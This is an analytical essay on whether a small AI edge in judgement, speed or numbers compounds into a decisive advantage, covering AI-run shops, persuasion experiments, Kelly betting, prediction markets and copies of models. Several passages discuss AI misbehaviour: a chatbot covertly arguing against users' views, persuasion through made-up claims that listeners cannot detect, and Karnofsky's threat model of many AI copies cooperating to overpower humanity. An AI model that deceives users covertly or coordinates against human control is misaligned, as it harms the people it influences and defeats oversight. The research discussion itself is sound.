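Barak and Edelman's thought experiment compares a firm run by an AI with one run by a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, whereas intelligence tests compare people with each other. In it, the advisers simulate the likely effects of each decision so that the human can understand the options before choosing. An AI chief executive would be worth hiring only if it offered something this arrangement can't provide.

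An AI might lead a firm better than a human by making intricate long-range plans, but Barak and Edelman think such plans are of little use in an unpredictable world. It might also have superhuman intuition, reliably making good decisions that it can't explain. They can't rule this out, but they see no evidence for it in current AI, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust such a system blindly when people disagree even about whether human chief executives are any good. One commenter added that customers and partners might prefer to deal with humans, which would give a human-led firm an advantage over an equally competent AI-led one.

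Boards could quickly give up their reluctance if AI-run firms started making more money. A human who approves nearly everything the advisers suggest isn't contributing much, and another commenter asked how easily a human with an AI adviser turns into an AI with a human attached. The comparison is most informative when the human sometimes overrules the advice, because only then can we check whether overruling it helps.

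Early trials of AI-run businesses have been small. In spring 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and lost money. A second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, mostly stopped the losses. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to prevent overly generous deals, but it often approved them.

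AI did better in a simulation. Andon Labs, the company that helped to run the shop, published a test in early 2025 in which a model manages an imaginary vending-machine business, starting with $500. The best model finished with about $2,200 on average over five attempts, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But in its worst attempt the model ended with less than it started with, so an owner might reasonably prefer a less intelligent manager who never loses money.

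These models are all old now, and most of their mistakes were ones that any competent shopkeeper would avoid. Those mistakes are evidence of AI's weaknesses in 2025, but they reveal very little about any limit on how well a business could be run. The newsletter business that Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch is a more recent test, but it doesn't compare the model with a human, and nobody knows the first year's results yet.

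None of these trials compares an AI manager with a human manager advised by the same AI. Researchers could assign half of a few hundred similar vending machines to AI managers and half to people with AI advice, then compare profits after a year. This would test shopkeeping rather than ten-year strategy, but it would be the first direct evidence on the comparison that Barak and Edelman care about.

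### Can machines out-persuade experts?

A chief executive also has to win over investors, staff and customers. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with this, because being cleverer than a child or a dog often does little to help a person talk the child out of a toy or the dog out of a bone. One commenter replied that a person is clearly better than another dog at getting the bone, because the person can offer something the dog wants more.

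*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

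The researchers recruited skilled opponents, including some of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers were professionals from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

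| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It may have helped slightly, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The best human, one of the coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

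The AI's lead came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. This also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups, those who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and listeners were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

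We would expect a tie if expert humans were already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in 50 words at a time, but the tie doesn't prove that they are. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by supplying information, which works best in long messages, so an AI that chose a better approach for short ones might still win. They also used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and there are now stronger ones.

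### From experiments to elections

The effects in these experiments faded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with an AI remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

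It is also hard to get people to sit through 14 minutes of argument, the typical length of a conversation, without paying them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more realistic situation. It randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation with it.

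Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot could argue only when users mentioned the policy, so its failure may reflect a lack of opportunities more than a lack of skill. But getting opportunities to persuade people is a large part of the difficulty of influencing an election.

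Campaigns have run into the same difficulty. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one American firm sent more than 3 million text messages before the 2026 midterm elections and got about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI, or roughly one for every 86 messages. Suppose each message went to a different person and each conversation was as persuasive as those in the experiments. The average shift among everyone contacted would then be

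(35,000 / 3,000,000) × 12.9 ≈ 0.15 points

before any fading. That could decide a very close race, but hardly any others.

AI-generated advertising doesn't seem to have decided the midterms either. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* puts spending on it at more than $187 million, mostly by Republicans, but the Democrats won a landslide that many polls had predicted. Many of these advertisements were too absurd to believe, however, so they are weak evidence about what skilled persuasion can do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people in total.

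*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI persuasion has been as effective in the real world as in experiments. Tadepalli thinks this matters beyond politics, because persuasion is one of the few hard-to-check tasks where we can compare test results with real-world results. The comparison is imperfect, since a shift of a fraction of a percentage point would be almost invisible in an election result, and campaigns on both sides can use the same tools. Still, AI can be more persuasive than any expert in a conversation and have little influence on a country.

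### Has the prediction about persuasion held up?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Most of the experiments above don't test this. Someone who changes her mind about a policy hasn't acted, and her new opinion may serve her interests better than the old one.

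In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and detected no effect of either conversation on donations.

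Giving away money is against a person's narrow self-interest, so this result counts against the prediction. But the most anyone could lose was £1, and many people are glad to help children. The canvassers also worked alone, had to type every message from scratch because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and may be more persuasive in person. A team with a library of prepared answers, the sort of simple tool Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, might have narrowed the gap.

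The more worrying cases involve much higher stakes, such as talking someone into handing over their savings or an engineer into switching off a security system, and they often depend on deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The donation experiment tested how well AI could persuade people with facts about what their money would do, so it is weak evidence of how well AI could deceive someone who had good reason to be suspicious.

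As worded, the prediction is therefore still open, but the reason behind it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor expected trained humans to be close to the limit, but in text conversations AI clearly outperformed the best humans researchers could find. This result matters even if the AI won by typing faster, as their defenders could argue, because typing speed is part of a machine's ability and people persuaded to give away money lose it however the AI persuaded them.

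Researchers could test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction more directly without harming anyone. They could give participants £50, truthfully tell them they will be better off keeping it, and let them lose it only by agreeing to a bad trade. An AI would then try to talk some participants into the trade, and a trained team with scripts and templates would try with the others. If the AI persuaded many more people than the team did, the prediction would be wrong.

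## When does a small advantage grow into a large one?

Slight advantages can accumulate. Step 5 of the argument, which concludes that the overall advantage is small, could therefore be false even if a superintelligence made only slightly better decisions than its human rivals.

The simplest example is a game in which two players start with *N* coins each. In every round the loser gives the winner one coin, and the stronger player wins 52% of the rounds. They play until one of them has all the coins. The stronger player's chance of winning the game is

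1 / (1 + (0.48/0.52)^N)

This is because every sequence of rounds in which the stronger player wins the game can be paired with one in which every result is reversed and the weaker player wins. The winner of the game always wins *N* more rounds than the loser, so the first sequence in each pair is (0.52/0.48)^N times as likely as the second. The two players' chances of winning the game therefore have the same ratio.

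| Coins each | Stronger player's chance of winning | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 |
| 5 | 60% | 25 |
| 20 | 83% | 330 |
| 50 | 98% | 1,200 |
| 100 | 99.97% | 2,500 |

The players' skill is the same in every row. Only the size of each bet changes, compared with what the players own.

*The Gambler's Ruin* (Norton, 2022) derives formulas that also cover players who start with unequal amounts. If the stronger player has 10 coins and her opponent has 90, she wins the game 55% of the time, whereas an evenly matched player would win 10%. Given enough rounds, a two-point edge can more than make up for having a ninth of the opponent's resources.

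The weaker player does better by making fewer, larger bets. Norton's example is a gambler who wants to double 50 chips by betting on red at an American roulette table, where red comes up 18 times in 38. If he bets one chip at a time, he has a 99.5% chance of losing everything. If he bets all 50 at once, the chance is 52.6%. Similarly, a company with slightly worse managers than its rival might prefer to stake everything on one new product rather than compete on prices every day for ten years.

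### Reinvesting the winnings

In the coin game, the stronger player gains 0.04 coins per round on average, no matter how rich she becomes. Her wealth would grow faster if she could raise her bets as she won.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast an advantage can grow. He imagined a gambler who learns baseball results over a private wire before anyone else and can still bet at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything and double his money each time. If it is right only 52% of the time, betting everything still gives the highest average winnings, but the average is misleading. After ten such bets, about one gambler in 700 has multiplied his money by 1,024 and the rest are bankrupt, which puts the average 48% above the starting amount.

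Suppose the gambler instead bets a fixed fraction *f* of his money each time, and wins with probability *p*. In the long run, the number of times his money doubles per bet is

p log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − f)

This is largest when *f* = 2p − 1, which is 4% for p = 0.52. The growth rate is then

1 + 0.52 log₂ 0.52 + 0.48 log₂ 0.48 ≈ 0.00115

doublings per bet, or one doubling every 866 bets. At one bet a month, that takes 72 years. At a hundred bets a day, it takes nine days.

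Kelly proved that this growth rate equals the amount of information the wire carries, in bits per bet. A wire that is right 52% of the time carries only about a thousandth of a bit per bet, but a gambler who bets often enough can still grow rich from it.

The growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the edge. A gambler who wins 54% of his bets needs only 216 bets to double his money, while one who wins 51% needs almost 3,500. Betting too much can cancel the advantage. A gambler who wins 52% of his bets gets practically no growth if he stakes 8% of his money each time, and if he stakes 10%, he loses half his money about every 700 bets. Even with the best stake, he has more than a one-in-four chance of having less money after 866 bets than he started with.

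Kelly's theory requires that the gambler be able to reinvest his profits and vary how much he bets. Someone who may bet only a dollar a week, with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet, gains four cents a week on average, or about two dollars a year, and that rate never grows.

### Winning without knowing the next card

Poker is a good test of whether a small edge can overcome luck, because nobody can predict a well-shuffled deck. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won 14.7 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands, for a total of about $1.8 million in chips.

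Libratus had no access to its opponents' cards or the cards still to come. It had calculated how often to bet, call and bluff so that its play would be hard to exploit, and each night it repaired weaknesses the professionals had found that day.

Brown and Sandholm put the statistical significance of Libratus's win at 99.98%. That implies that the result of a single hand typically varied by about 14 big blinds, roughly a hundred times Libratus's average gain per hand. A player with that edge would be ahead about 54% of the time after 100 hands, 63% after 1,000 and 85% after 10,000. Someone who watched for an evening could easily have concluded that Libratus was no better than the professionals.

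Libratus's winnings added up but didn't compound, because both players started every hand with the same number of chips.

Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which pieces they are facing, hides far more information than poker. Expensive attempts to build a program that could beat the best humans had failed, but in 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported one that was far better than any human and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. So hidden information and luck don't by themselves keep machines close to the human level. But running a firm is much harder to practise than Stratego.

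### From $35 to $1.9 million

An extreme example of compounding by an AI user comes from Kalshi, an American prediction market. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million there in seven months.

His money doubled nearly 16 times, or about once every two weeks. By Kelly's formula, a bettor who won 52% of even-money bets would need more than 13,000 of them to match that growth, or about 64 a day. One who won 60% would need only about 540. Astral Codex Ten points out that a person may need hours to find one mispriced contract and hours more to decide what to bet, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

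When Astral Codex Ten asked whether he could do it again in another seven months, Summer said no. His AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi, and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. Multiplying his money by the same factor again would have given him about $108 billion. Kalshi's total trading volume in the third quarter of 2026 was about $142 billion (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*).

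A bettor runs into this limit long before owning the whole market. Only a limited number of people will sell at a given price, so each purchase uses up the cheapest offers and makes the next one more expensive. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a simulated portfolio for testing the company's forecasts. For this reason, its method starts by checking how many contracts are on offer at each price. Kelly had noticed the same effect at racetracks, where extra bets on a horse lower its odds, and thought it probably happened in the stock market too.

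A large forecasting advantage can earn little in total when little money is traded, as happened in the 2024 American elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what traders would have earned on Kalshi by following various forecasts. Trading on the forecasts of the site FiveThirtyEight would have earned 58 cents per dollar in races for individual House districts, but those contracts made up less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts. None of the forecasting models would have made a profit on the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million.

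Rivals can also copy a winner. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) reconstructs the trades of individual accounts on Polymarket, another prediction market, and examines whether others could copy the winners' strategies in practice.

### How much of it was luck?

The Hindustan Times ranks Summer's return as the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. We hear about him because he won, and reporters don't interview the people who lost their $35.

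In a fair game, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million before going broke is at most 35/1,940,000, or about one in 55,000, whatever system the player uses. So if a million people tried it with bold enough bets, about 18 would succeed by luck alone. An extreme return therefore doesn't prove skill by itself, although few people gamble this way and fees would reduce the number of winners.

There is other evidence that Summer is skilled. According to South Park Commons, an investor in Preseen, the company's bot finished first of 164 in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it won another, on financial questions, against human forecasters. Luck in Kalshi bets can't explain those results. But when Astral Codex Ten wrote about the bot in July, it had dropped to about 40th in the summer Metaculus Cup. Most likely, Summer had a real edge and was also lucky to win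 as much as he did.

Other AI traders have lost money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March. All six lost between 16% and 31%. One of xAI's Grok models was up 15.5% on 6 February but finished down 20%, so a report on 6 February would have made it look successful. The models lost only about 1% on average in four weeks on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets. They are also several generations old now. FutureSearch's newer system was up 6% between June and September on a $100,000 portfolio, according to the Hindustan Times.

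The gap between the buying and selling prices of a contract, a cost that Zhang and colleagues mention, can wipe out a small edge. It is often 2 to 5 cents. Someone who pays 52 cents for a contract with a 52% chance of paying a dollar makes nothing on average, even if the midpoint between the two prices is 50 cents.

They also stopped the models from putting more than 15% of their money into any one market. Without such a limit, overconfidence can ruin a trader who has an edge. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks it has a 90% chance of paying a dollar. Under Kelly's rule, she would stake 75% of her money. If the real chance is 70%, the contract is still underpriced, but a trader who kept making bets like this would lose half her money about every five bets.

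A study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts gives a better idea of how common skill is. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of the accounts profited persistently, from the majority's losses. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that another 29% were lucky winners, who made 69% of all the gains. Among accounts that looked skilled on one set of events, 44% still looked skilled on a different set, compared with about 10% of skilled mutual-fund managers in published studies. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill.

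The skill may also be narrow. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) measures profits from predicting whether an event would happen separately from profits from predicting its timing. It estimates that between 1.4% and 3.8% of the accounts tested had real skill at predicting timing, and that almost none had skill at predicting whether the event would happen.

### Which contests allow compounding?

A small advantage compounds only if there are many rounds and the winner can reinvest the gains. The results must be mostly independent, so that one piece of bad luck doesn't decide hundreds of rounds at once, and no single loss can be big enough to end the game. The advantage must also last as the winner succeeds, which it won't if the winner runs out of opportunities or rivals copy the method.

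Suppose two firms, one of them run by an AI, compete for ten years. The AI-run firm has a 52% chance of making the better decision each time, and the firm that makes the better decision more often wins. If only 21 decisions matter, about two a year, the AI-run firm has a 57% chance of winning. Its chance rises to 67% with 121 decisions, about one a month, and to 99% with 3,651, one a day. The same skill therefore gives a marginal advantage if a few big decisions settle the contest, but an enormous one if thousands of small decisions do.

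Whether the decisions are independent matters just as much. If all of a month's daily decisions depend on the same guess about what customers want, the 3,651 decisions amount to only about 120 independent ones, and the AI-run firm's chance drops from 99% to about 67%. In the 2024 presidential election, for example, Donald Trump won all seven battleground states. A trader who had backed him in each would have won seven bets, but the bets were so closely related that they amounted to little more than one.

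Outside finance, firms are the strongest case for a small advantage compounding, because they make many small decisions about prices, stock and advertising and can reinvest what they earn. The compounding can still be slow. If an AI-run firm grows by 11% a year and a rival that started at the same size grows by 10%, the AI-run firm needs 77 years to become twice as large as the rival. If it grows by 20% a year, it needs eight. Growth is also limited by how much customers can spend, and rivals can hire away staff or copy a successful product. A badly chosen merger can cost more than years of better pricing have earned.

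Science meets most of the conditions. Researchers can run many experiments, most failures do little harm, and a new method or instrument can help with the next discovery. AI research is an especially important case because the systems it produces can do more AI research. But projects may not be independent when many of them rely on the same theory, and publication lets rivals catch up, as it did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A laboratory that keeps its methods secret protects its lead but loses outside criticism that might catch its mistakes.

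In politics, the most important contests are rare. A party with a 52% chance of winning each American presidential election would win most of the elections in a century only about 58% of the time. Campaigns also make thousands of smaller decisions about which voters to contact and what to tell them. But the gains don't always last until the next round, since most of the AI's effect on opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded within months. Donations are easier to reinvest, and a party in office can sometimes change the rules in its own favour. But its opponents can also unite against it, and they have more reason to as its lead grows.

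A side that wins slightly more of a war's many small contests, such as drone attacks and attempts to break into computer networks, may gradually wear the other down. But the enemy learns from each contest and can copy the drones it captures. A government fighting for its country's survival also can't choose to risk only 4% of what it has, as Kelly's gambler does. One mistaken decision to start a nuclear war could wipe out everything a state had gained by winning thousands of small engagements.

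## How much do speed and numbers add without better foresight?

An AI that never forecasts or judges better than the best humans could still think faster than they do, work without rest, and run as many copies that learn from each other's experience. If those advantages alone could bring power, then step 4 of the argument, which holds that power depends on long-range planning, is false.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

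In their Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence. All six increase as computers improve, and none requires better foresight. AI systems can take in and produce information faster than people, think faster, and keep far more in working memory. They can move to a better computer. Their owners can copy them exactly, along with everything they have learned, and the copies can share new experience directly.

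A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a copy of an AI model that thinks at human speed and never stops does the work of about 4.4 people. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expected in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the computers used to train a powerful model could also run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies at the lower speed would do as much thinking as about 44 million full-time employees. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he used a similar number, asking readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

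Copies are also getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Total effective computing power grows faster, roughly tenfold a year, because companies also keep buying more hardware. But more advanced systems might each need much more computing power, and competitors, such as attackers and defenders of computer networks, could spend all the savings trying to outdo each other.

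The report also lists seven frictions that could slow AI progress:

- a shortage of good training data
- the growing demand for money, energy and other resources
- the limits of today's neural networks
- the increasing difficulty of research
- a reliance on concepts that humans invented
- the difficulty of evaluating systems that outperform people
- deliberate slowdowns, for example after an accident

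Several of these would mainly limit each system's ability, which we already assume stops at the human level. Genewein and colleagues think enough fast copies could still take AI far beyond that level collectively. Resource costs and deliberate slowdowns matter more here because they limit how many copies anyone can run.

Running more copies of an AI system could offset the increasing difficulty of research. According to an estimate in the report, keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI systems could do this work and the cost of running each one fell fourfold every year, then after about two years, running 18 times as many would cost about the same as running the original number did at the start. They would still have to wait for experimental results.

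The benefit of shared experience depends on how quickly results arrive. Suppose an AI-run insurer uses 10,000 copies to talk to customers, and each has 50 conversations a day. That is 500,000 a day, about as many as one human agent has in 40 years. If the copies could pool what they learned, each would start the next day with decades of experience, and might soon judge customers better than any human. But if the 10,000 copies ran one firm together for ten years, they would see only one ten-year result.

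### Could human-level ability be enough?

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity without being any more intelligent than people. He assumes that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky thinks their numbers and resources would be enough to win if they all worked together against humans.

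The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. Many of today's models get their best results by reasoning at length before they answer, which uses more computing power. If a human-level system needed 100 times as much computing power to run as Karnofsky assumed, there would be several million copies instead of several hundred million.

Karnofsky's conclusion also depends on the copies cooperating. He considers the objection that different companies and governments would have AI systems that balanced each other, and replies that this wouldn't help if the systems shared goals that conflicted with ours. He is right, but if many of the systems kept working for people, humans would have many AI systems on their side too.

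In a comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay, Steven Byrnes describes a more extreme case, an AI that could do the work of ten trillion people at 100 times human speed and has trillions of robot bodies around the world. It would do as much thinking as 10^15 people, about 125,000 times the number alive today. It still couldn't forecast day-to-day weather a year ahead, but it could design, build and repair far more than humanity can.

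Byrnes's example shows that AI has ample room to surpass humans, but it doesn't show how much of that room a real firm could use, because much of the AI's power in the example comes from robots. Without robots, ten trillion AI minds would spend a lot of their time waiting for people to build things.

### What could a firm do with thousands of forecasts?

AI can already make forecasts much faster and more cheaply than humans. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. $10,000 would buy 2,000 AI forecasts at $5 each. Other start-ups probably charge hedge funds and governments more, and human and AI forecasts may differ in quality, but we can suppose for now that they are equally accurate.

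If the price of a forecast fell from $10,000 to $5, a firm could use forecasts for decisions that were previously too small to justify one. A forecast that saves a shop $200 on average by preventing it from ordering too much stock would be worth buying at $5 but not at $10,000. A chain of shops could spend $10,000 on 2,000 of these forecasts and save $400,000. For the same $10,000, a manufacturer could forecast every week for 40 weeks whether each of its 50 suppliers was likely to fail, and look for a replacement as soon as the risk rose.

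Cheap forecasts also let a firm compare more options, which can make up for lower accuracy. Suppose it wants to choose a factory site, and both the true values of the sites and the forecasts of them follow bell curves. If it picks the site with the best forecast, it can expect to gain

r × m

standard deviations over an average site. Here *r* is the correlation between forecasts and true values, and *m* is how far the highest of the forecasts is above their average, which is typically 1.54 standard deviations for 10 sites and 2.75 for 200. A firm that examines 10 sites with excellent forecasts (r = 0.8) gains about 1.23. One that examines 200 with mediocre forecasts (r = 0.5) gains about 1.37.

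AI forecasters can also practise on the same question many times, which people can't do once they have learned the answer. Developers can give an AI a snapshot of past data, test it on a question whose answer is now known, erase its memory and try again with different instructions. With 2,000 forecasts, a developer could test 20 versions of a method on 100 past questions.

Making more forecasts doesn't extend the prediction horizon. If nobody can tell what customers will want in nine years, a firm that makes 2,000 forecasts will only get the base rate each time.

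### Faster thinking doesn't shorten the waiting

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job is of limited use if the rest takes as long as before. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If thinking is 90% of the project and becomes 100 times faster, this is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.

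| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of a project's time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster. Once thinking is fast, further progress has to come from shortening everything else. The paper adds that AI may also speed up the other stages, such as finding and fixing errors, and that real projects do some work in parallel, so the formula doesn't set a permanent limit.

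Human approval can be one of the slow parts of making a decision. Suppose a decision takes humans nine hours of analysis and an hour of the chief executive's time. If AI advisers do the analysis 100 times faster, a human-run firm decides in about an hour and five minutes. An AI-run firm speeds up both parts and decides in six minutes, about 11 times as fast. That difference could be decisive in stopping a cyberattack. But if each firm then has to wait a week to see how customers react, the AI-run firm completes the whole cycle less than 1% faster.

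*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, treats human judgement about the unfamiliar parts of a task in the same way. Extra AI agents can't speed up those parts, but they can handle more routine work in the same time. A firm with many copies of an AI may therefore gain more from running more projects at once than from finishing each one sooner.

Suppose a drug trial takes five years and each drug has a 10% chance of success. A firm that tests one drug at a time will wait 50 years on average for its first success. If it could test 20 at once, its chance of at least one success in the first five years would be

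1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

even though no single trial was any faster. It would need enough money and patients for 20 trials, however, and the copies can't supply the patients.

### Which limits loosen over time?

Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He names five factors that limit its benefits:

- *Slow physical processes.* Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
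- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little evidence to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Amodei thinks even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than today's humans and computers.
- *Human constraints.* Laws, habits and governments can all slow a change or prevent it.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

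The limits set by physical laws don't loosen. Those set by intrinsic complexity hardly do, although an agent can often correct its course instead of predicting further ahead. The other three limits can loosen considerably. Researchers might learn to test in cell cultures what now requires live animals, or build a larger particle accelerator to collect missing data. AI could help make clinical trials more efficient. But these changes take time, and human constraints can also tighten if people become alarmed about AI.

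Amodei expects having more researchers to help most with finding new research tools. He thinks many more talented researchers could make discoveries like the gene-editing method CRISPR at least ten times as often. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system it is based on, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay is good evidence that ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, but weaker evidence for a tenfold increase, because we don't know how many other ideas remain unnoticed.

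*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviews published evidence on how much AI could speed up each stage of research. It estimates that current systems could roughly double the speed, and that future ones could make thinking tasks up to 100 times faster and laboratory work up to 25 times faster. A project that split its time equally between the two would become up to 40 times faster. If 10% of the project's time went on waiting for animals or patients, AI could not shorten that wait, and the rest was still split equally, the project would become only about 8 times faster.

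The eight senior researchers they interviewed doubted that AI could greatly speed up the design and execution of experiments, but thought it plausible that AI could greatly speed up writing and publishing papers. All eight expected scientists' slow adoption of new tools to be a serious bottleneck. The estimates are based on present research methods, so they are little guide to what would happen if AI found a substitute for the slowest experiments. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, doubted that anyone could confidently rule out such substitutes, since AI might put more thought into a problem than our whole civilisation ever has.

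If an AI-run firm competed with a human-run firm for ten years, speed and numbers would give it a large advantage in software, where it could try something and see the result within minutes. Its advantage would be much smaller in a business that depends on long clinical trials or planning permission, at least until it found a way to need fewer trials or permits.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

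Asking many people for their opinion works well if their mistakes are independent, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ* across questions, then *N* copies are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 15 models on questions that ask for rough estimates of hard-to-know quantities. The typical correlation was 0.906, so 30 copies were worth about 1.1 independent ones, and a million would be worth hardly any more. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error of a single one by just 1.7%. When the copies discussed their answers, they agreed much more closely but were still wrong by about as much.

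These models were fairly small and answered without extended reasoning. But Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found a similar problem with leading models on 113 forecasting questions. The best team of five forecasts came from four different models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate alone, but leaving it out made the team's forecasts worse than leaving out any other model, because its forecasts differed more from the other models' forecasts.

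Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors.

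*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds in earlier research. This probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. Spiro measured each error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so two perfect forecasters who both said 70% would have identical errors. Some of the correlation therefore comes from error that no forecaster could avoid. But the models did much worse than the human crowd on the same questions, so they must have shared some avoidable mistakes too, if only because they hadn't seen the latest news.

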